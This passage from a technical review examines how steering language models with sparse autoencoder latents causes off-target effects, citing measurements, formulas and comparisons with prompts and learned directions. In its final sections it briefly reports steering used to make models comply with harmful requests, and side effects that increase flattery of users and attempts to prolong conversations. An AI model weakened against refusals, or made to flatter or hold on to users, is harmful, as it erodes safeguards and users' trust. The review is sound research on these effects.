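Hoang and colleagues tested three SAEs, each with about 65,000 latents, on the residual stream after Gemma-2-2B's twelfth layer. The ReLU SAE is trained with a penalty on total activation, like the one described at the start, and the TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest activations. The Matryoshka SAE also limits the number of active latents, and it is trained so that smaller portions of its dictionary can reconstruct the activations on their own.

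The table counts the latents with each shape, leaving out those with too little evidence. The low-dimensional column includes eight latents whose effects mostly lie along one line but don't meet the test for a single direction or for opposite directions.

| Latents | Assessed | Undefined | Diffuse | Low-dimensional | Opposite or clustered | Single direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, all three SAEs | 239 | 159 | 74 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
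| Stored facts, ReLU | 7,715 | 4,760 | 1,860 | 1,078 | 12 | 5 |
| Stored facts, TopK | 1,167 | 441 | 277 | 424 | 11 | 14 |
| Stored facts, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 759 | 452 | 530 | 3 | 6 |

Only 25 of the 10,632 latents for stored facts, or about one in 425, had the same effect every time. The share was higher among latents for operations, at 3 in 239, but that is only three latents. Two of them are in the Matryoshka SAE, in the lookup and made-up-category tasks, and may be the same latent counted twice, since those tasks have several latents in common.

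The groups differ more clearly in how often the effects were low-dimensional, which was true of 19% of the latents for stored facts and about 1% of those for operations. Low-dimensional effects are easier to deal with when steering than diffuse ones. They still vary with the sentence, but a few basic changes account for most of the variation, so someone steering the latent could learn what to expect from a moderate number of test prompts.

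The 239 is a total across tasks and SAEs, so it counts some latents more than once. It also includes 57 from the translation task, none of which had a single-direction or low-dimensional effect. Without those, 3 of the remaining 182 latents had a single-direction effect, so such effects are still rare.

The differences between SAEs are harder to interpret. Low-dimensional effects were more common in the TopK SAE (36%) than in the ReLU SAE (14%), but the RAVEL set was more than four times as large for the ReLU SAE. A set that large probably includes many latents with little connection to countries, which would lower the share with low-dimensional effects regardless of the SAE's quality.

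### When a varying effect is still on-target

A latent for copying can have the same function in every prompt and still have diffuse effects on the logits. The word to be copied changes from prompt to prompt, so removing the latent lowers a different logit each time. FEGA compares effects token by token, so it would classify a perfect copying latent as inconsistent, even though a label such as "copies the word that followed earlier" could describe it accurately.

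A fairer test of such a latent would measure its effect in terms of the operation. For example, a researcher could record how much removing the latent lowers the logit of the correct answer in each prompt. If the logit falls in nearly every prompt, the latent has a consistent on-target effect. The ablation tests above are similar, but they remove whole sets of latents and report average accuracy, so they don't show whether any one latent is consistent.

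The argument that a latent's effect varies with context is weaker for stored facts. France is the same country in every sentence, so there is more reason to expect that removing a latent labeled "France" will affect the same words each time.

Hoang and colleagues use a hypothetical "France" latent to explain why a latent might have different effects in different contexts. Removing it could raise the logits of other countries, such as Japan, in one sentence, push the model towards another language, such as Spanish, in a second, and change only the grammar in a third. They did not measure these particular changes, but the example fits their finding that latents for facts rarely have a single-direction effect.

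In this example, the off-target effect depends on the sentence. When the latent stops supporting "France", other words have to become more likely. These are mostly places after "She was born in" and mostly languages after "The menu was written in". The latent adds the same direction to the residual stream in both cases, though its strength can differ, and the model's later layers turn it into different side effects.

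An off-target effect found with one kind of prompt may be absent with another, and vice versa. Steering with Anthropic's gender latent raised age bias by 13 points on multiple-choice questions about pairs of people, but it may not do so in job references or stories. It helps to report both the average effect and how much it varies between prompts. If steering raises a score by 4 points on half of the prompts and lowers it by 4 on the rest, the average change is 0, but the average size of the change is 4.

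These results don't show how much of the inconsistency comes from the latent and how much comes from the rest of the model. Running FEGA on random directions of matching size would help separate the two. If the effects of random directions varied just as much across contexts, the later layers would be the likely cause, and a better dictionary might not make steering much more predictable. The reversals that Braun and colleagues found are also evidence that SAEs aren't the only cause, since their steering directions didn't come from an SAE.

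### How far the results apply

All of these results come from one layer of one small model, and consistency may be very different elsewhere. Duan (2026) reports in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* that the cosine between individual effects and their mean averages about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B, but above 0.8 in Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. Hoang and colleagues also measure effects only at the final logits. A latent with diffuse effects there might have consistent effects a layer or two after the SAE, before the rest of the model spreads them out.

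Hoang and colleagues selected latents for their role in five tasks, so the proportions don't describe the dictionary as a whole. They determined each latent's shape from between 8 and 64 contexts in one task. The prompts within a task are much alike, and a latent that looks consistent could look less so with more varied prompts. However, the strict thresholds probably exclude many latents whose effects agree fairly well. The many undefined shapes are best read as a lack of evidence for any particular pattern.

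FEGA also removes latents, while most steering amplifies them. Removal changes the activations only where the latent is active, and by no more than its natural strength. FEGA therefore doesn't test passages where the latent is inactive, which may be where much of the off-target change in the Anthropic tests arose. Strong amplification might also have more uniform effects than removal by overwhelming the differences between sentences, though the uniform result could be nonsense.

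A latent's effect can also change as steering gets stronger. Michael A. (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered latents that activated most strongly on text in which an AI says it is only an AI. Under steering, the output switched to a contemplative voice in a Qwen model and a collective "we" in a Gemma model. Neither removing these latents nor testing them at a single strength would have revealed either voice.

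## How far one latent's change spreads inside the model, and whether it can be predicted

Adding a latent's decoder direction to the residual stream changes the input to every later layer, and some of those layers then change their outputs too. One latent may therefore change the activations of a handful of later latents or hundreds. An evaluation such as BBQ detects only the changes that affect the model's answers to its questions. Counting the later latents that change measures the spread without depending on the choice of evaluation. In 2026, two groups of researchers tried to predict how a latent would behave under steering, using numbers from the SAE itself.

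### The first-order formula

Let h be the residual-stream vector at the steered layer, and let φⱼ(h) be the activation of latent j in a second SAE at a later layer. The function φⱼ is complicated, because it includes every layer in between. But over a short enough step, any smooth function is close to a straight line, so its change is roughly the slope times the length of the step. For a function of a vector, the slope is the gradient ∇φⱼ(h), which lists how fast φⱼ rises along each coordinate. Additive steering replaces h with h + αd, so the change in the later latent is

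Δuⱼ = φⱼ(h + αd) − φⱼ(h) ≈ α ∇φⱼ(h) · d

The gradient is the direction to which latent j is most sensitive. Its dot product with the decoder direction d is large when d points along the gradient and zero when the two are perpendicular. Steering a latent therefore affects many later latents if its decoder direction overlaps with their gradients.

This invented example has a residual stream with three dimensions and four later latents. The table shows the predicted changes at α = 1 for two steered latents, X with decoder direction (1, 0, 0) and Y with decoder direction (0, 1, 0).

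| Later latent | Gradient | Change from steering X | Change from steering Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | (0.3, 0.03, 0) | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| C | (0.02, 0.8, 0) | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| D | (−0.2, 0, 0.7) | −0.2 | 0 |

If a change above 0.05 in either direction counts as movement, X moves three later latents and Y moves one, although their largest effects are similar. At α = 3, every change is three times as large, so X moves all four later latents and Y moves two. The ratio of the counts falls from 3 to 2. Stronger steering pushes the effects of small overlaps over the threshold, so a count taken at one strength may not rank latents correctly at another.

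Similarly, the logits change by approximately αJ(h)d, where J(h) is the matrix of slopes of every logit with respect to every coordinate of h. Both J and the gradients depend on h, so they differ from one text to the next. This is one reason for Hoang and colleagues' finding that the same latent rarely has the same effect in every context.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula is an approximation for small changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that changing a latent's activation must also correspond to a meaningful change in the original activations.

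A linear approximation often works well between two SAEs. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examines how single latents in one SAE affect single latents in another and reports that 88% of these relationships are linear. In about 2.5% of samples, though, the later latent changed a lot even though the slope was close to zero.

One likely reason is that steering can switch on inactive latents. Suppose the input to a later latent's ReLU is −0.3, so the latent is inactive and its gradient is zero. The formula predicts no change at any steering strength. But if steering raises that input by 1, the latent becomes active at 0.7. Such latents are especially important for studying side effects because they were inactive on the text before steering.

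Models also dampen small changes to their activations. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated the residual stream at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length constant, and measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved. These barely moved at small angles but changed quickly beyond a certain angle. If a model corrects small errors in this way, gentle steering would spread less than the first-order formula implies, and stronger steering could move many later latents at once.

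The resistance was weaker along directions that probably correspond to concepts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim compared single directions with mixtures of two and summarised the result with an exponent p. At p = 2 only the size of a push matters, and above 2 the model is more sensitive to the single directions than to mixtures. Directions made from pairs of contrasting prompts gave a p of about 2.3 across six models. Decoder directions from an SAE for Gemma-2-9B gave smaller values that were still above 2, and random directions gave about 2. The difference is modest, since an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as either one alone to have the same effect, which is about 5% further at p = 2.3.

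Other evidence suggests that direction matters a good deal under heavy steering. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted the decoder directions of three latents at once in a small Qwen model, and compared this with random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount. A detector for text that had collapsed into placeholders flagged 7 of 72 completions with the three latents and 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The random directions did harm too, reducing the variety of words in the output by about a third.

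### Measuring stability and spread

Duan measured the effects of steering 300 latents in each of four models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Duan used existing SAEs and excluded latents that almost never or almost always fire. Each latent was tested on three kinds of 48-token Wikipedia passages: those where it fired most strongly, those where it fired weakly or not at all, and random ones. To steer, Duan added the latent's decoder direction at the last token of the passage, with a coefficient of α = 1.

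Stability is the degree to which the effect on the logits points the same way in every context. Write Δℓᵢ for the change in the logits in context i and m for the average of these changes over n contexts. Then

stability = (1 / n) × Σᵢ cos(Δℓᵢ, m)

This signed score falls if steering pushes the logits in opposite directions in different contexts. Duan also computed an absolute version that ignores the sign of each cosine, so a latent whose effects lie along one line scores well even if their direction sometimes reverses.

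Each Δℓᵢ is part of the average it is compared with, so even unrelated effects score slightly above zero. If the effects in n contexts are all perpendicular and of equal size, the signed score is 1/√n, or about 0.06 for the 256 contexts in a later Gemma test. Groups of Gemma latents in that test scored between 0.07 and 0.10, barely above this value. Their absolute scores were about 0.2, so some of the disagreement between contexts came from effects that changed sign.

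To measure spread, Duan ran a second SAE at a later layer and counted the latents that moved there. The counts cover a fixed panel of frequently active latents, 1,024 of them in Llama:

C = average number of panel latents that change by more than 0.05

E = average length of the change in the logits

spread per unit of effect = C / E

Dividing by E stops a latent from looking clean only because steering it does very little. But C and E grow at different rates as steering strength increases, so the division doesn't fully remove differences in strength. The ratios also can't be compared between models, because logits and activations have different scales in each model, and the second SAE was one layer after the steered layer in Pythia, two in GPT-2, and four in Gemma and Llama.

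A more basic weakness of the count as a measure of off-target effects is that Duan didn't use labels. If steering a latent for France activates a later latent for Paris, that counts the same as activating a later latent for tax law. Some of the movement in C may be how the on-target effect reaches the output. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) defines damage similarly, as the change in alignment with every meaningful direction except the target, so a shift towards Paris would also count as damage there. A panel of frequently active latents also misses rare ones, including many with narrow labels.

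The steering was weak. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the average length of the residual stream at about 772 in instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and 35 in instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. An added vector of length 1 would be about 0.1% of that length in Gemma and 3% in Llama, though Duan steered earlier layers, where the lengths may differ. Steps this small suit the first-order formula, but they are much smaller than the change from clamping a latent at several times its maximum.

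### Predicting spread before steering

The first-order formula suggests which properties of a latent to examine, but it needs gradients, which require running the model. Duan instead used cheaper statistics, none of which requires any steering:

- Decoder geometry includes the length of the latent's decoder and encoder vectors, and decoder crowding. Crowding is the average absolute cosine between a latent's decoder direction and those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary.
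- Activation statistics describe how often the latent fires and how its activation is distributed.
- Co-activation statistics describe how many other latents fire in the same contexts, and how evenly.
- Direct-logit statistics come from multiplying the decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits. The result is the effect the latent would have if no later layer responded to it.

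Crowding is a proxy for the overlaps in the formula, because a direction close to many others in the first dictionary is more likely, though not certain, to overlap with many later sensitivities.

Duan combined the predictors with ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large weights, and tested it on latents not used to fit it. The score was the rank correlation between predicted and measured values, which is 1 if the predictions put the latents in the right order and around 0 if they are useless. The main version excluded the size of the latent's activations, to check that it was doing more than identifying strong latents. The table compares it with two baselines, one using only how often a latent fires and the other only the size of its activations. The gains are averages over eight measures of stability, spread and effect size.

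| Model | Gain over frequency | Gain over activation size | Correlation with C | Best single predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | +0.390 | +0.249 | 0.556 | Decoder crowding, for C (0.466) |
| Pythia-70M | +0.421 | +0.299 | 0.613 | Length of the direct-logit vector, for C (0.391) |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.193 | +0.182 | 0.381 | Length of the encoder vector, for signed stability (0.350) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.451 | +0.386 | 0.631 | Length of the direct-logit vector, for C (0.464) |

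The frequency baseline is easy to beat because its correlation with C was close to zero in every model except Gemma, where it was 0.138. A predictor that beats it by 0.4 therefore has a moderate correlation with C, enough to rank latents roughly but not to predict the side effects of steering with a particular one.

Llama has the largest average gain of the four models, but its average covers a different set of eight measures from the other three. One of these, E, measures the size of the effect on the logits, not side effects, and had a gain of 0.761. Without E, Llama's average gain is about 0.41, level with GPT-2 and Pythia.

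Strength probably explains some of Llama's other results too. Decoder vectors in this SAE vary in length, so adding one copy of d is a stronger push for some latents than for others. Decoder vector length had a correlation of 0.727 with E and 0.414 with C. When Duan predicted spread per unit of effect instead, the correlation was 0.474, compared with 0.161 for frequency alone, which is a clear gain but smaller than the one for the raw count.

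To check whether strength also explained the stability results, Duan removed the part of each stability score that effect size, steering value and natural activation could account for. The predictions for signed stability still correlated with the remainder at 0.56 in GPT-2, 0.49 in Pythia and 0.37 in Llama. In Gemma the correlation was 0.24, and for absolute stability it was close to zero.

The best predictor varied by model. In GPT-2, crowded latents moved a larger number of later latents, as the first-order formula suggests. In Pythia, geometry alone hardly predicted the count (0.087), although crowded latents were less stable. In Gemma, the best predictor was encoder length, which is puzzling because additive steering never uses the encoder vector. Encoder length must be a stand-in for something else, and it may not work in another dictionary. Someone with a new model would have to steer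 a few hundred latents first to learn which statistics matter.

These predictors are for side effects, while *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) uses an output score to predict on-target steering. The score compares the tokens that a latent's direction favours with the latent's actual effect on the text. Latents with high scores steer much better, but the score does not measure what else changes.

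### Choosing latents by predicted spread

Duan tested whether a researcher could use the predictions to choose better latents, which a correlation across 300 latents doesn't show. Duan trained the regression on some latents and ranked others by a score that rises with stability and falls with spread per unit of effect. After filtering to keep expected effect sizes similar, Duan put the highest-ranked latents in a "clean" group and the lowest-ranked in a "messy" group, with 25 to 32 latents in each, then steered both groups on new passages.

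The table shows absolute stability (higher is better) and spread per unit of effect (lower is better). Selection used only decoder geometry for GPT-2 and every predictor except activation size for the other models.

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Spread, clean | Spread, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
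| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

In GPT-2, the clean latents had less spread and better stability, although the difference in spread (p = 0.020) isn't significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Pythia, only their stability was better. They also had larger effects on the logits, so the spread ratios for the two groups aren't quite comparable. In Llama, the clean latents had about 26% less spread but no better stability, and the two groups had nearly equal effect sizes. In Gemma, they had 4% less spread, which is statistically significant but tiny, and no better stability.

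The Llama difference is also small in absolute terms. Multiplying the ratios by the average effect size of about 12.8 gives roughly 2.7 later latents moved in the clean group and 3.6 in the messy one, out of a panel of 1,024. A push this weak doesn't spread far in either group, so the result is mostly about how latents rank.

Comparing the best-ranked latents with the worst-ranked also exaggerates the practical benefit, because a researcher without the predictions would not deliberately choose the worst. Duan included a third group of latents chosen at random. In Gemma, its spread was 0.434, almost the same as the clean group's 0.433, so screening did not help on that measure. In GPT-2, the random group's spread was 3.83, worse than the clean group's 3.49, but with 32 latents in each group the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.082). The clean group in GPT-2 had a clearer advantage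 over the random group in stability (p = 0.004).

The clean latents' advantage in spread may not hold at realistic steering strengths. Duan repeated the GPT-2 test at α = 0.5, 1 and 2. The clean latents stayed more stable at all three, but at α = 2 they no longer had significantly less spread per unit of effect. This can happen because, as in the example with latents X and Y, a stronger push makes a latent with few strong overlaps start to move later latents that it overlaps only slightly.

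### Whether a larger dictionary narrows the effects

Anthropic's researchers hoped that a larger SAE would have latents with narrower effects, and O'Brien and colleagues suggested trying one for the same reason. Duan compared two SAE widths, but the comparison tests how well the predictors work and does not directly measure how far the effects spread.

The comparison used Llama SAEs with about 32,000 and 128,000 latents, with the same layers, texts and steering. The predictors still worked in the larger dictionary, where the gain over the frequency baseline was +0.420, compared with +0.451 in the smaller one. Screening worked less well. In the larger dictionary, the clean latents had a spread of 0.248 and the messy ones 0.293, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.088). A version that used only direct-logit statistics improved stability (0.258 against 0.210) but not spread.

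Clean and messy latents both had slightly more spread per unit of effect in the larger dictionary than in the smaller one (0.248 against 0.209 for clean latents, and 0.293 against 0.281 for messy ones). This comparison therefore gives no sign that larger dictionaries produce narrower effects. It doesn't show that they make spread worse either, because Duan also widened the later SAE, which changed the set of latents that could move. A fair test would steer latents from both dictionaries at strengths that give equal on-target effects, then count the later changes with the same second SAE, or preferably with evaluations of behaviour.

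There are reasons to doubt that width alone would help. Adding a given vector to the residual stream has the same effect whether it comes from a dictionary of 32,000 latents or 128,000, so a larger SAE can help only by offering better directions. Its directions may also be closer together. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 refusal-related latents from each of two SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 0.392 in the SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.547 in the one with 65,000.

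Closer neighbours can be harmless. If they are finer versions of the same concept, like the eleven "San Francisco" latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary, steering one would mostly affect the others, which could reasonably count as on-target given the label. They are a problem when they have similar directions for some other reason, and we can't tell the two cases apart from crowding alone.

The number of latents allowed to be active at once may matter as much as the width. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) measures how many of the model's possible next tokens change when a latent is removed from GPT-2 small. For a list of logit changes x, the measure is

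(Σ|x|)² / Σx²

This measure equals the number of affected tokens if all of them change equally, and it is smaller if a few changes dominate. Effects became narrower as the SAE kept more latents active per token, but the trend reversed at 512 active latents, in a residual stream of 768 dimensions. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found a related pattern, in which directions from SAEs with fewer active latents changed the model's predictions more. Perhaps each latent has to represent more of the activation when few can be active, so steering with one disturbs more. Comparisons of width that let the number of active latents vary would confuse its effect with that of width.

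### Crowded latents take less steering

Changes to latents in dense neighbourhoods may spread more widely, but these latents generally needed less steering in experiments by Khan and colleagues on versions of Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3. They measured how strongly each of several hundred latents had to be steered to raise a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. The rank correlation between neighbour density and the required strength was −0.546 in Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, the strongest result, and −0.188 to −0.220 in Llama. In Qwen3, density did not predict the required strength among the latents that reached the threshold.

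Their explanation uses the same overlaps as the first-order formula. If two decoder directions have a cosine of c, adding α times one also shifts the activations by about αc along the other. When a latent's neighbours also promote refusal, steering with that latent therefore produces more refusal. Consistent with this, the neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of latents that were hard to steer.

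Khan and colleagues did not measure off-target effects, and their argument could imply larger or smaller ones for crowded latents, which shift their neighbours more for a given push but need a smaller push. Suppose a crowded latent has a cosine of 0.4 with each neighbour and reaches the target at α = 2, while an isolated one has a cosine of 0.15 and needs α = 5. They then shift each neighbour by nearly the same amount, 0.8 for the crowded latent and 0.75 for the isolated one. Duan found that crowded GPT-2 latents spread more, but steered every latent at α = 1, so the finding doesn't show which kind has larger side effects at the same on-target effect.

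The way they scored refusals also hides some side effects. Before calculating the refusal rate, they excluded completions that had broken down under steering, for example into endless repetition. At layer 20 this removed about 24% of them. A latent that often ruins the model's output could therefore still count as easy to steer if the remaining answers were refusals.

Khan and colleagues have published a plan for the missing test. They propose to measure changes on unrelated benchmarks, possibly GPQA and TruthfulQA, both at the strength each latent needs and at a low strength shared by all of them. For each latent, they would record the average size of the change and the share of benchmarks that change. Applying Duan's count to the same latents would show whether the number of later latents that change is related to the off-target behaviour a user would notice.

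## Prompts and other steering methods compared with single latents

Prompts, fine-tuning and steering directions learned from labelled examples can also have off-target effects. Comparing these methods with a single latent helps show whether an off-target effect is specific to that latent, provided their on-target effects are similar in size.

### Prompts about abortion and immigration

In the appendix to Anthropic's tests of 29 latents, Durmus and colleagues tried five prompts about abortion and five about immigration, ranging from strong support to strong opposition. Each prompt described a set of views and told the model to answer accordingly. The table gives the percentage of anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers under each prompt. The appendix swaps the captions of its two on-topic tables, so the figures here follow the column headings.

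| Prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly pro-abortion rights | 13.05 | 40.85 |
| Generally pro-abortion rights | 12.8 | 16.3 |
| Mixed feelings about abortion | 46.5 | 34.2 |
| Generally anti-abortion | 83.0 | 51.45 |
| Strongly anti-abortion | 68.05 | 48.45 |
| Strongly pro-immigration | 38.7 | 6.4 |
| Generally pro-immigration | 29.6 | 4.3 |
| Balanced view of immigration | 50.65 | 24.2 |
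| Cautious about immigration | 51.85 | 51.9 |
| Strongly anti-immigration | 51.0 | 55.2 |

Prompts about abortion changed answers about immigration, and vice versa. Anti-immigration answers ranged from 16.3% to 51.45% under the abortion prompts, and anti-abortion answers from 29.6% to 51.85% under the immigration prompts. As with the pro-life latent, a push to the right on one issue tends to go with a move to the right on the other.

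The size of the spillover depends on which prompts we compare. Switching from the "generally pro-abortion rights" prompt to the "generally anti-abortion" one raised anti-abortion answers by 70 points and anti-immigration answers by 35, a ratio of 0.5. Steering the pro-life latent from −5 to 5 raised them by 50 and 21.6 points, a ratio of 0.43. Switching from the strongest pro-abortion-rights prompt to the strongest anti-abortion one had an effect on abortion answers closer to the latent's, 55 points, but raised anti-immigration answers by only 8, a ratio of 0.15. The latent's ratio falls between those of the two prompt pairs, so these results don't show that it spills over more than a prompt does.

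The strongest prompts had some odd effects. The strongest prompt for abortion rights produced far more anti-immigration answers than the milder version (40.85% compared with 16.3%), and more than the "mixed feelings" prompt. The strongest anti-abortion prompt produced fewer anti-abortion answers than the milder one. Perhaps extreme instructions make the model's answers on an unrelated topic more random, which would move them towards 50%.

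The appendix has no row for the model without a prompt, so we can't tell which prompts raised a score and which lowered it. Three immigration prompts gave between 50% and 52% anti-abortion answers. If the unprompted model also scores near 50%, only the pro-immigration prompts affected abortion answers. If it scores near 30%, the balanced and restrictive prompts had most of the effect. The "mixed feelings" prompt isn't a baseline either, because it tells the model to support parental notification and limits on late-term abortions.

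Even so, these results make it more likely that part of the pro-life latent's off-target effect comes from the model's own association between the two issues. Durmus and colleagues concluded only that the comparison between prompting and steering was "not clear-cut".

They didn't run the equivalent test for gender and age bias, but there is some indirect evidence. *Investigating Bias Representations in Llama 2 Chat via Activation Steering* (2024) reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, seems to make the model associate different social biases more closely. One suggested reason is that the model learns to treat them all as topics it should refuse to discuss. A steering vector for one kind of bias could also be useful for another, particularly if the first kind has better data. If Claude 3 Sonnet associates biases in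 the same way, many methods of raising its gender bias would also raise its age bias.

### The AxBench scores

Wu and colleagues compared steering methods on a much larger set of targets: 500 labels from SAEs for two instruction-tuned Gemma-2 models. They tested whether each method could make a model include the labelled concept in its replies to ordinary instructions. For each concept they tried 14 steering factors on ten instructions, using five to choose the best factor and the other five to score it.

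A language model rated every reply 0, 1 or 2 on three measures: how well it included the concept (C), how well it related to the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

overall = 3 ÷ (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The overall score is 0 if any of the three scores is 0. A reply that fully includes the concept, only loosely follows the instruction and is fluent scores 2, 1 and 2, which gives an overall score of 1.5. An otherwise perfect reply that leaves out the concept scores 0 overall, as does a stream of repeated words about the concept.

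The table shows each method's overall score, averaged over two layers in each of the two models, and the share of concepts on which it beat adding an SAE latent's decoder direction, with ties counted as half. ReFT-r1, DiffMean, LinearProbe and SSV learn a direction from 144 labelled examples per concept.

| Method | Overall score | Wins against the latent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 94.5% |
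| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| DiffMean | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE latent, added | 0.165 | 50% |
| LinearProbe | 0.098 | 43.0% |
| SAE latent, clamped | 0.088 | 41.6% |
| SSV | 0.026 | 34.3% |

Prompting scored about five times as high as adding a latent and ten times as high as clamping one. Two of the four directions learned from labelled examples did worse than adding a latent.

The low averages mean that most steered replies scored zero on at least one of the three measures. The lowest possible overall score above zero is 1, for a reply that gets 1 on every measure, so an average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5% of replies scored above zero. The overall score doesn't show whether the rest left out the concept, ignored the instruction or broke down. Only the last two are side effects, so the gap between prompting and latents in the table doesn't measure their off-target effects.

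The SAE results also partly reflect the quality of the automatic labels, which Wu and colleagues say often describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. If a label is wrong, the latent gets a low concept score for failing to produce a concept it may never have represented. They tried to correct for this by choosing the latent that best detected each concept in their labelled examples. This raised the average detection score (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) from 0.695 to 0.917. The steering score stayed about the same (0.157, compared with 0.165 before), so a latent that detects a concept better isn't necessarily better for steering.

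A mismatch between model and SAE explains little of the latents' scores. The SAEs for the 2B model came from the version without instruction training, yet latents scored almost the same in the 2B model as in the 9B model (0.164 against 0.166).

The clamping result is puzzling because clamping and adding are the same operation wherever a latent is inactive, so they should score about the same on most text. Clamping can also weaken a latent that is already active, but this doesn't explain the gap, since a variant that never lowers the latent scored only 0.090.

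The problem may lie in how the researchers calculated the latent's current activation, z. Their printed formula for clamping leaves out the SAE's activation function, which would normally set z to zero on most tokens. Without it, z would usually be negative, so the shift c − z would be too large even for a small c. This is also consistent with the odd result that small clamp values affected the model in much the same way as large ones. The formula may be shorthand for code that does something different, but until someone checks the code, the figure of 0.088 is weak evidence against clamping in general.

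### Comparisons at equal on-target strength

The table above uses the best steering factor for each method, which doesn't equalize their on-target effects. One method may score best with weak steering that barely expresses the concept, and another with strong steering that damages the reply.

Wu and colleagues also plotted each method's instruction score against its concept score at every steering factor. Raising the factor lowered the instruction score for every method, so the trade-off isn't unique to SAE latents. ReFT-r1 had the highest concept score at any given instruction score, so it keeps its advantage over the latents when their side effects are equal, at least on this measure.

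*Does Steering Break Your Model?* extends this design to 23 methods, including prompting, fine-tuning, a random control and two ways of choosing an SAE latent. It uses the same 500 concepts with new training examples. It also measures a wider range of side effects, including losses of fluency, knowledge, maths ability and truthfulness, and changes in refusal and social bias. The researchers plotted a composite of these side effects against the concept score.

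In both the 2B and the 9B Gemma-2 models, any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt also had larger composite side effects. For example, A-PSR, which learns a direction and adjusts its strength at each token, raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2 in the 9B model, with an average normalised loss of 0.12 on the other measures. Methods that optimise their intervention on labelled examples tended to have better trade-offs between concept expression and side effects than methods that don't, such as SAE latents.

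This comparison is the fairest available evidence that single latents have larger side effects than prompts, but it has limits. A composite measure can hide a large change in one behaviour, such as age bias, among many small ones. A prompt also has no strength setting, so it provides only one point on the graph. A latent could therefore still have smaller side effects than some milder prompt at the same concept score.

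### Side effects of steering without an SAE

*STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measured the side effects of five steering methods that do not use SAEs. Each method finds a direction from contrasting examples. DIM and ACE remove the direction from the model's activations, while CAA, PCA and LAT add it. The aims were to make a model comply with harmful requests, reduce its hallucinations or reduce its bias. After steering for one aim, the researchers tested the model on 17 datasets covering seven areas of behaviour.

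They summarised the side effects in a score called entanglement, the root mean square change over the N datasets outside the target area:

entanglement = √( (1/N) × Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² )

Squaring stops a rise on one dataset from cancelling a fall on another. If three datasets change by +3, −4 and 0 points, the average change is about −0.3, but the entanglement is 2.9.

Entanglement was below 2% for reasoning questions in every case. It was much larger for social behaviours, such as flattering the user or trying to prolong the conversation, and for moral and political judgements. The highest figures were above 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and around 5% in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B. These are averages over methods and datasets. Individual changes were sometimes far larger, and some social behaviours worsened by as much as 76%.

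Some of these off-target changes resemble the ones in Anthropic's grid. Steering that reduced Qwen's implicit bias, as measured by BBQ, sometimes worsened its explicit bias, as measured by whether it agreed with toxic statements. Steering Gemma to stop contradicting the text in its prompt also made its political answers more left-leaning, while steering Llama for the same purpose made its answers more right-leaning. If both effects came from an association common in the models' training data, we would expect both models to shift the same way, so the political shifts seem to depend more on the particular model and steering direction.

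The way a side effect is measured can also produce an apparent one. The researchers first scored the political questions by searching each reply for a valid option, but steered models often answered in an invalid format. Comparing the probabilities of the two options gave very different results, so the researchers switched to that method. Under the first method, a failure to follow the format could have looked like a change of political opinion.

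Siu and colleagues normally limited side effects by rejecting any direction that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions, as measured by a KL divergence above 0.1 from the unsteered model. Removing this limit increased entanglement in most cases, often more than doubling it, and made steering for harmfulness and hallucination at least as effective. Steering only when the prompt resembled the target kind of input gave a better trade-off. For harmful requests, it was as effective as steering without the limit, and entanglement was closer to the level with the limit. This method worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions look too much like ordinary instructions.

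These results show that off-target effects occur without SAEs, but not whether steering with latents causes larger or smaller ones. The study includes no SAE latents and doesn't compare methods at equal on-target strength. It divides effectiveness by entanglement, but this ratio, like Duan's spread per unit of effect, doesn't fully remove differences in strength. For harmful requests, the ratio was between 4.5 and 9.4 for ACE and DIM, but below 1 for the three methods that add a direction. A negative ratio must mean that steering made the target behaviour worse, because entanglement can't be negative, though the researchers interpret it as side effects outweighing the improvement.

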